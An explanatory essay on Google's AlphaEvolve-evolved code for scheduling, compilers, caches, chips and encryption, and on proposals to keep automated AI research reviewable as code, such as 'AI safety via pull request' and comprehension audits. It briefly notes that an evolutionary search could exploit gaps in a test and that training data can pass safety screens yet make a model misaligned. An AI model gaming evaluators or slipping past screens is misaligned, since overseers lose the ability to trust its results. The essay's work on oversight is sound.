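Google could have used deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error. Novikov and colleagues say they chose AlphaEvolve because its code performed better and also had the four advantages named in the announcement: interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment. They don't describe the neural network or give its results. Because the code also performed better, the decision doesn't show how much efficiency Google would have given up to get a readable program.

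Ease of deployment is the simplest of the four to defend. The function needs eight arithmetic operations, runs on any processor, and can go into the scheduler like any other code change. A small neural network could also run on ordinary processors, but the scheduler would need software to load and run it, and engineers would need a way to retrain it. In *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) list complex training and deployment, slower decisions and safety concerns among the reasons that many computer systems don't use neural networks.

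These drawbacks are not always prohibitive. Google's compiler, which turns source code into programs a machine can run, already uses a neural network to decide when to inline a function, or replace a call to it with a copy of its code. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to evolve C++ code that makes this decision instead, with the aim of making the compiled programs smaller. Across more than ten of Google's production programs, the evolved code reduced size by 8.79% on average, compared with 8.52% for the neural network. The network was about two years old, so a newly trained one might have done better. But the result suggests that a company can avoid the extra machinery of a neural network for inlining without losing performance.

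None of this requires anybody to know why the code works, but debugging requires more understanding. If Borg's function ranks a machine surprisingly low, an engineer can calculate the four terms and see which one is responsible. For machine B, 4 of the 5.5 points come from $y/x$. The engineer can write a test for that case, change one term and run the test again. The formula also shows which cases to test. For example, a job that requested no cores would make $x$ zero and cause a division by zero. Borg may never send such a job, but a reviewer would know to ask whether it could.

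Engineers can also test a neural network and return to an earlier version if a new one fails, but they can't inspect separate terms in it as they can in the Borg function. To change one of those terms safely, they still need to know what it contributes across many jobs, which requires an explanation or more simulation.

The code lets a reader predict the function's scores, but not all of its effects. Anyone with a calculator can rank the four machines in the table. A reader can also see that switching from gigabytes to megabytes never changes a score, because the function uses only ratios. But where a job goes also depends on the other objectives that Borg combines with the score. The benefit depends on the jobs too, as with the packing rules, so the 0.7% can't be calculated from the formula alone.

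Interpretability is the least specific of the four claims. The function is readable, and the fractions partly explain why it works, because balanced machines strand fewer resources. It is less clear why the function should prefer emptier machines, since best fit prefers fuller ones. Novikov and colleagues say only that the function suits Google's workloads and capacity. They do not report running the simulator without $x + y$, which would show whether those terms help.

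Even a trivial program can leave open the question of why it works. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues evolved a rule for the order in which a compiler assigns values to a processor's registers, its small, fast storage slots. The search ended with a function that returns the same number for every value, and it performed about as well as the elaborate rule people had written. The function is easy to read and predict, but the reason it works must lie elsewhere in the compiler, which evidently already supplies the values in a good enough order.

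### What a code review can catch

Chen and colleagues print an inlining policy with 143 lines of logic, compared with 2,115 in the standard version. They attribute its brevity partly to the removal of redundant branches, but warn that "compactness should not be conflated with general maintainability". The standard version also has to serve more purposes.

A close reading supports the warning. The policy sets a limit on the size of the functions it will inline, and this line lowers the limit for functions that the programmer wants to keep small:

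```cpp
CurrentThreshold = std::max(0U, CurrentThreshold - CONSERVATIVE_INLINE_PENALTY);
```

These are unsigned integers, so if the subtraction goes below zero, the result wraps around to about 4.3 billion. The call to `std::max` keeps that number, although it appears to be there to stop the limit from falling below zero. The printed values work as intended, since 25 minus 20 is 5. According to a comment near the top, people can tune such values. If an engineer doubled the penalty to 40 to make the policy stricter, the compiler would start inlining some of these functions whatever their size, such as those that take no arguments and have several callers.

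Benchmarking with the current values would not reveal this, but an experienced C++ programmer could spot it in review. The policy also contains a bonus for undefined arguments that never applies, because the compiler classifies undefined values as constants and the code checks for constants first.

Dwivedula and colleagues print an evolved heuristic with a similarly suspicious line. Their system, PolicySmith, evolves rules for computer systems, and this rule decides which objects to remove from a cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. The researchers describe one of its conditions as a penalty for old objects, but the code compares the time of an object's last access with a percentile of `ages`. If `ages` holds ages, as the paper's list of inputs indicates, the line compares a point in time with a duration. If access times are recorded as calendar times, the penalty would never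 apply. The heuristic still matched or beat all 14 established methods on the data used to evolve it, so no one could have detected a problem from its score.

Reviewers can find such faults only if they can follow the code. In *ArchAgent*, Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design cache rules for processors. They gave the language models tips on making the rules explainable, but the models sometimes did not follow this advice and produced complex rules that were hard to understand. The researchers then lowered the scores of longer programs and checked by hand that the final candidates could realistically be built in hardware.

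### Workloads the simulator did not contain

A reviewer can see that the Borg function ignores disk space and network traffic, but can't tell from the code whether that matters. If a new kind of job made machines run out of network capacity first, the function would not account for it. Its scores would still look reasonable, and an engineer would find the problem by measuring the data centers.

The packing rule c14 was readable but failed badly on new data. Cache rules provide another example. *Agentic Architect* (2026) reports an evolved version of *Mockingjay*, a leading human-designed rule, that improves on it by about half a percent. On traces of Google workloads that the search had not used, both rules were much less effective, although the evolved one stayed about 1.2% ahead. Gupta and colleagues simulated 100 million instructions per candidate to save time, and some of the gains disappeared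 in longer runs.

The evidence is better for Google's inlining policy. Chen and colleagues tested it on four monthly snapshots of an application whose code kept changing, and the reduction stayed between 5.75% and 5.95%. This is a reason to trust the policy for a few months, but it comes from measurement, and the same results would be an equally good reason to trust a neural network.

Dwivedula and colleagues propose accepting that heuristics are specialised and evolving a new one whenever the workload changes. Using the language model for eight of their searches cost about $7 in total. They acknowledge that detecting workload changes and evaluating a heuristic without deploying it remain open problems. If a company replaced its heuristics every week, its engineers would have little time to study each one, so readable code would help mainly with quick checks and repairs.

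### Kernels and circuits

People can rely on some evolved code without an explanation of how it works, because it has to do exactly what the old code did, only faster or with less hardware. The old code is the standard of correctness. A scheduling heuristic has no such standard, because it is meant to make different decisions from its predecessor.

AlphaEvolve's first change to a TPU, one of Google's AI chips, removed unnecessary bits from a circuit used in matrix multiplication. To check such a change, engineers have to establish that the old and new circuits always give the same output. A circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. With 32-bit numbers, there are about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, too many to try, so engineers need a proof or a formal checking tool. Novikov and colleagues report that the chip's designers confirmed the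 change. They also say that it used the engineers' standard language, which fosters trust, and that software used later in the design process independently found the same saving.

In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues quoted Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, on a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of TPUs. Engineers are unlikely to have chosen the circuit because it was easy to follow. They can't replace a circuit after manufacture, as they could the Borg function, so they have to establish that it is correct beforehand.

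The checks vary for kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculations on such chips. One evolved heuristic chooses how to divide a large matrix multiplication into blocks. Any choice gives the right answer, so a bad one can only slow the calculation. Novikov and colleagues collected realistic matrix sizes, used half in the search and kept the rest for testing. The heuristic made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

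AlphaEvolve also edited code that a compiler had generated for FlashAttention, a standard method for one of the main calculations in language models. Developers don't normally edit such code by hand. The evaluator compared each version with the original on random inputs, and the fastest version ran 32% faster than the original. Random tests can miss a rare error, so human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. To do this, they had to understand why it was equivalent to the original, even if they didn't know why it was faster.

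### Encryption on Google's chips

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) shows both how much tests can achieve and where an explanation is still useful. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, but is extremely slow. Within 24 hours, AlphaEvolve cut the time for a central step of one such scheme from 10 milliseconds to 4. It made two operations in another scheme 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast.

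For the first scheme, the evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran the evolved code, decrypted the results and compared them with the right answers. The code had to handle lookup tables with three inputs, but an early version of the test didn't cover every value. The researchers extended the test to check them all, to keep the search from exploiting the gap.

The change that saved the most time removed a step that converted one set of numbers to 8-bit integers before multiplying them. The researchers explain that this step was unnecessary because the numbers always lie between 0 and 255 and the chip's own format, bfloat16, represents them precisely enough.

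This explanation also shows when the code could fail. The format has eight significant binary digits, so it can store every whole number up to 256 exactly, but it rounds 257 to 256. If someone changed the encryption settings so that larger numbers appeared, the code could give wrong answers. Tests with the current settings would not reveal this, but an engineer who knew why the conversion was unnecessary would know what to check.

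Encryption code can also return the right result and still leak a secret, for example through the time it takes to run. Gorantala and colleagues cite this kind of risk as a difficulty in using AI for cryptography, and chose homomorphic encryption as a first case because the data stays encrypted. A person reviews the best program before it goes into the library. The researchers would like software to check automatically that the old and new code are equivalent, but call this an unsolved research problem.

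### Evidence from the vendor

Google released AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026. Beyer (2026) promises "human-readable, optimized code" in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*. Customers write their own evaluators, so they are responsible for making them good enough.

*Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) quotes customers who value different things. The quantum computing company qBraid says it received something it could "read, verify, and understand". The payments company Klarna praises "deep architectural rewrites no engineer would have tried". At JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers, engineers still control the benchmark, the review and the decision to release. VentureBeat also notes that readable code fits into companies' existing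 review and testing procedures. This benefit is modest but plausible, and it doesn't require anyone to be able to explain the whole program.

Google selected these endorsements for a product launch. Most of the technical evidence also comes from Google, whose researchers wrote or co-wrote the work on Borg, compilers, cache rules and encryption. PolicySmith comes from the University of Texas at Austin, but its co-author Swarat Chaudhuri also worked on AlphaEvolve.

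The Borg function, the inlining policies and the code for the faster encryption step are public, so outsiders can check them. But the Borg simulator, the workloads and the heuristic that the function replaced are not available, so nobody outside Google can reproduce the 0.7% figure. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025), which is Google's own marketing, repeats the figure without new evidence. Google also does not report whether its engineers find faults faster in the evolved function than in a neural network, a comparison that would directly test debuggability.

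## Keeping the products of automated AI research in readable code

Google runs the Borg function's code directly, so the code is the finished product. When AI systems do AI research, their code is usually a means of producing a neural network that nobody can read. One possible safeguard is to let these systems hand over only code, such as training scripts, loss functions and definitions of a network's architecture. People could then at least follow what changed from one version to the next.

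### The case for handing over only code

Suppose an AI agent is trying to improve the way a company trains its language models, and proposes this change:

```diff
- loss = cross_entropy(scores, next_words)
+ loss = cross_entropy(scores, next_words) + 0.0001 * (scores ** 2).mean()
```

The first line is the old loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word. The second is the new version, which adds a term that penalises very large scores. A reviewer who knows the field can understand the change in a minute. Engineers can train a small model with each version and compare the two. If the change causes trouble later, they can restore the old line, and an auditor can look up who approved the new one.

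The agent could instead train the model further on its own and hand over the result. Nearly all of the model's billions of numbers would then be slightly different, and a reviewer would learn almost nothing by comparing them with the old ones. This matters more as changes add up. People can remove the fortieth of a hundred changes to a script and train again, but to undo the fortieth of a hundred rounds of direct changes to the model, they would have to return to an earlier copy and lose everything that came later.

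Nobody seems to have published this exact proposal. The closest is *Constructability*, a 2024 forum post by Segerie and Gédéon, also known as "AI safety via pull request". A pull request is a proposed change to a program that other people review before accepting it. *Constructability* proposes that the AI system itself consist of plain code, perhaps with a few small neural networks, instead of a large opaque model. A powerful AI system confined to a laboratory would write the code, and only audited code would leave the laboratory.

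*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) is a small public project that puts part of the idea into practice. An AI agent edits one file, trains a language model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model predicts text better than before. The code that prepares the data and measures the result stays fixed in a separate file. Karpathy chose to have the agent edit a single file partly to keep the changes "reviewable". In his introduction, he jokes about a future in which the code is "a self-modifying binary that has grown beyond human comprehension".

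Other proposals also aim to keep automated AI research understandable, but don't require its products to be readable code. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) argues for keeping people involved in the research, and Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* argues that laboratories and regulators must be able to understand the knowledge that AI produces. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors check whether researchers understand the work they accept.

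### A readable script and an opaque model

A very small training script, made up for illustration, shows how little the code can reveal about the model:

```python
w = [0.0, 0.0]
for (a, b), answer in data:
    error = w[0] * a + w[1] * b - answer
    w[0] -= 0.1 * error * a
    w[1] -= 0.1 * error * b
```

The script starts with two numbers set to zero and adjusts them after each example to reduce the error. When the inputs $a$ and $b$ vary between 0 and 1, both numbers approach 1 if each answer is $a + b$, but they approach 1 and −1 if each answer is $a - b$. Someone who reads the code can tell how the program learns, but not whether it will learn to add or subtract.

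Here it's easy to find out by looking at the two numbers. A language model's training script works similarly but adjusts millions or billions of numbers. The file in *autoresearch* contains the whole model and its training loop in about 630 lines, according to a guide by the software company Verdent. None of those lines specifies how the trained model will answer a question.

The script, the data and the random seed describe the network completely, but only as the brute-force program describes the largest cap set. People have to run a long computation to get the object, and then they still have to study it. Researchers have made progress in explaining what happens inside networks, but Barez (2026) writes that their methods "rarely connect understanding to action". The audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose don't require researchers to explain a model's internals or the root causes of its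 behaviour, because nobody in the industry can reliably do so.

So readable research code doesn't make the resulting models understandable. A reviewer of the new loss term could predict that it will make the model's scores smaller, but not whether it will make the model more or less truthful.

The example also shows that a rule about code is incomplete, because the data alone determined what the program learned. Screening the data doesn't fully solve this. Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. A broader rule could require agents to hand over their data too, but a language model trains on far more text than any team could read. If an agent generates the data with a script that calls another language model, people can read the script, but the other model writes the data.

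### Replacing the network with code

The more ambitious version of the proposal avoids the opaque network altogether. Its best test so far is LeaPR, a method introduced in *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (Poesia and Sampaio, 2025). A language model writes short Python functions, called features, that each calculate one number from the input. Decision trees then combine these numbers into a prediction. Each step in a tree checks one condition, such as whether White's pieces are worth at least three points more than Black's, and the result leads to another check or to a prediction.

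Poesia and Sampaio tried two ways to get useful features. The first adapts FunSearch and scores each feature by how much the trees rely on it. The second grows a tree, finds the branch where it makes the most errors, and asks the language model for a feature that would separate the cases there. When a tree for handwritten digits confused 5s with 8s, the model wrote a function that counts the loose ends of pen strokes, because 5s have more of them than 8s. A run of the second method cost between $0.50 and $5 with GPT-5-mini.

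The table compares the best LeaPR result on each task with a neural network and with decision trees that received the raw input.

| Task | Trees on raw input | LeaPR | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: same move as the Stockfish program | 14.5% | 33.5% | 30.3% |
| Handwritten digits: accuracy | 95.6% | 96.9% | 98.8% |
| Pictures of clothing: accuracy | 88.3% | 88.5% | 90.9% |
| Detecting AI-written text: F1 score | – | 98.8 | 99.0 |

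LeaPR came close to the neural network on three tasks and beat it at chess, where LeaPR learned from 200,000 positions and the network from 50 million. But the chess comparison makes LeaPR look stronger than it is. Other researchers had trained the same kind of network on 500 million positions, and it matched Stockfish's move 58.5% of the time, while LeaPR barely improved with more than 200,000 positions. On the clothing pictures, the generated features added only 0.2 percentage points to what the trees achieved without them.

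#### Fifty thousand lines for chess

A single LeaPR chess model can use up to 50,000 lines of generated code. At 300 lines an hour, one reviewer would need about four working weeks to read it. It would be easier to read than most programs of that size, because no feature depends on another and a reviewer can take them one at a time. Poesia and Sampaio consider this independence a limitation, since deep networks get much of their power from building features out of other features. Letting LeaPR's features build on each other might improve performance, but it would make the code harder to read in pieces.

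Even someone who had read every feature couldn't predict the model's output by hand. The model consists of 500 trees, each up to 50 questions deep, so a single position can require 25,000 comparisons. To find out which features mattered, Poesia and Sampaio used SHAP, a separate method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. They then relied on the language model's descriptions of the features.

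One of the printed chess features shows the risk. It is described as a "weighted sum of attackers near each king", but the code counts only pieces that attack the king's own square. So the result is zero unless a king is in check, no matter how many pieces attack the squares around it.

The descriptions were more useful in another experiment, where a LeaPR model had to tell land birds from water birds. It correctly classified every land bird photographed on land, but only 84% of those on a water background. For one of its mistakes, two of the three most influential features checked for vegetation. People could see from the features that the model had learned to judge the background instead of the bird, which a neural network's training script would not have shown.

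#### The cost in performance

Segerie and Gédéon built a small prototype that gives another estimate of how much accuracy is lost when a system is built from separate parts. It recognised pictures of one type of flower by combining tiny networks for petals, leaves and other parts. They could replace the petal network with another without a noticeable loss in performance, but the whole system was right only 76% of the time, compared with 92% for a single small network and 50% for guessing. The prototype was an early attempt, so a better one might narrow the gap.

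A rule that restricts only what the agents hand over should be less of a burden, because the company can still train a large network. Anthropic tests each new model's research ability by having it speed up a script that trains a small AI model, according to *When AI builds itself*. Claude Mythos Preview made the script about 52 times as fast on average, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The product was code, so the rule would have allowed it. Anthropic doesn't report how readable the faster scripts were, and nobody seems to have measured how much requiring readable code would slow automated research.

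The rule would also exclude learned parts of the training process, such as a network that scores a model's answers by how well they match human preferences. Segerie and Gédéon describe a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements. Researchers also spent two hours writing a scoring function by hand, but it produced a less elegant backflip. In a later system called Eureka, a language model wrote scoring functions that beat those written by experts. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that such functions would beat a score learned from people.

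### More code than people can review

AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies. Anthropic reports that by May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code being added to the company's codebase, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. At that rate, an engineer who used to spend an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code would need a full working day to review it as carefully. Anthropic acknowledges that human review has become a bottleneck.

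People still direct most of this work. According to Globaia's summary of an assessment by the independent evaluator METR, AI mainly assists Anthropic's researchers and can't yet make the most important contributions on its own. But people can direct work without understanding it. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

They also measured how review has changed in more than 2,000 public AI code repositories. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the share of changes without signs of AI use that another person formally reviewed stayed at about 80%. But the number of comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of its earlier level for these changes, and to 36% for changes with signs of AI use. Accounts that submit changes in bulk received much less review of any kind.

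Bodkin and colleagues interpret the fall in comments as a sign of reduced attention. However, regular contributors who used AI were submitting about three times as much code as before, and three times the code at 36% of the rate gives roughly the same number of comments. Reviewers may be working as hard as before but spreading their effort over more lines. Clearer code would also need fewer comments, so the figures don't directly measure understanding.

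The amount to read is more manageable with *autoresearch*. Verdent's guide says that Karpathy's two-day run tried about 700 changes and kept 20, which cut the time to train a model to a given standard from 2.02 hours to 1.80. A person can easily read 20 changes. But Karpathy wants to go from one agent to a "research community of them", as Fortune (2026) reports. If the same share of changes were kept, a thousand agents that each ran 100 experiments overnight would leave almost 3,000 changes to read.

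InfoQ (2026) reports a more radical response, which is to stop reviewing generated code, keep the tests and rewrite the code whenever it needs to change. This may work for software whose tests cover what users need. But a training script can pass its tests by producing a model that predicts text well, which is weak evidence of how the model will behave.

### Limits, tests and reviewers

A size limit would keep the amount of code to read manageable. Segerie and Gédéon note that the chess program Stockfish stayed at about 14,000 lines for ten versions while its rating rose from 2,748 to 3,528, so a program can improve a great deal without growing. But in 2020 its developers added a neural network, which suggests that plain code was no longer enough for the best play. A limit of 630 lines would leave a LeaPR chess model with about a dozen of its longer features. Limits can also encourage dense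 code, which is harder to read line by line.

Companies could also require deletion tests, in which researchers remove each accepted change to check that it helps. Karpathy's 20 changes improved training time by an average of only 0.6% each, and after 700 attempts some of them may have been kept by luck. Removing each in turn would take 20 training runs, or about 36 hours. Testing every pair would take another 190 runs, or two weeks. The largest models are too expensive to train repeatedly, so researchers would have to run these tests on small ones.

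Results from small models don't always carry over to larger ones. Anthropic describes an experiment in which AI agents looked for better ways to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and what the strong model could achieve when trained on correct answers, while two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. But the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

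Machine reviewers are cheap enough to check every change. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Its engineers had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third would be an improvement. The estimate doesn't include false alarms, or mistakes that make a research result wrong without breaking the website. If only machines read the code, there is also less reason to insist that it be readable to people.

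Software can instead help people decide what to read. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) describes a system that directs reviewers to the results most likely to be important or faulty. This saves time, but people then depend on the software to identify what matters.

Research has become much easier to reproduce independently. On CORE-Bench, a test in which AI systems rerun the code from published papers and check the results, the success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. Anthropic has published the code for its experiment with the agents. The experiment used about $18,000 of computing, which other laboratories could afford, though few could afford to repeat the training of a leading model.

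Rerunning the same code also repeats any mistake in how it measures success. A stronger test would give a second team only a written description of the idea and ask them to implement it. If they got the same improvement, that would show the idea works without the original code. This would mean doing part of the work twice and would be a big change from current practice. Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues note in *CodeScientist* that people usually judge automated research by reviewing the papers, with little evaluation of the code.

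Bodkin and colleagues propose audits that test whether staff understand the research they are responsible for. Auditors would pick a piece of research and question its team for about ninety minutes, without letting them use AI to answer. If the team couldn't explain the design, the code and the reasons for the main decisions, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until they could. No company has tried this yet. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month trial with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time.

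If teams fail to understand a share $f$ of their work, the chance that $n$ random audits find at least one case is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If nobody understood one in ten changes, 22 random audits would have a 90% chance of finding at least one of them, but only a 2% chance if it were one in a thousand. Random audits can therefore reveal that a company is losing track of its research in general, but they would probably miss a single change that nobody understood.
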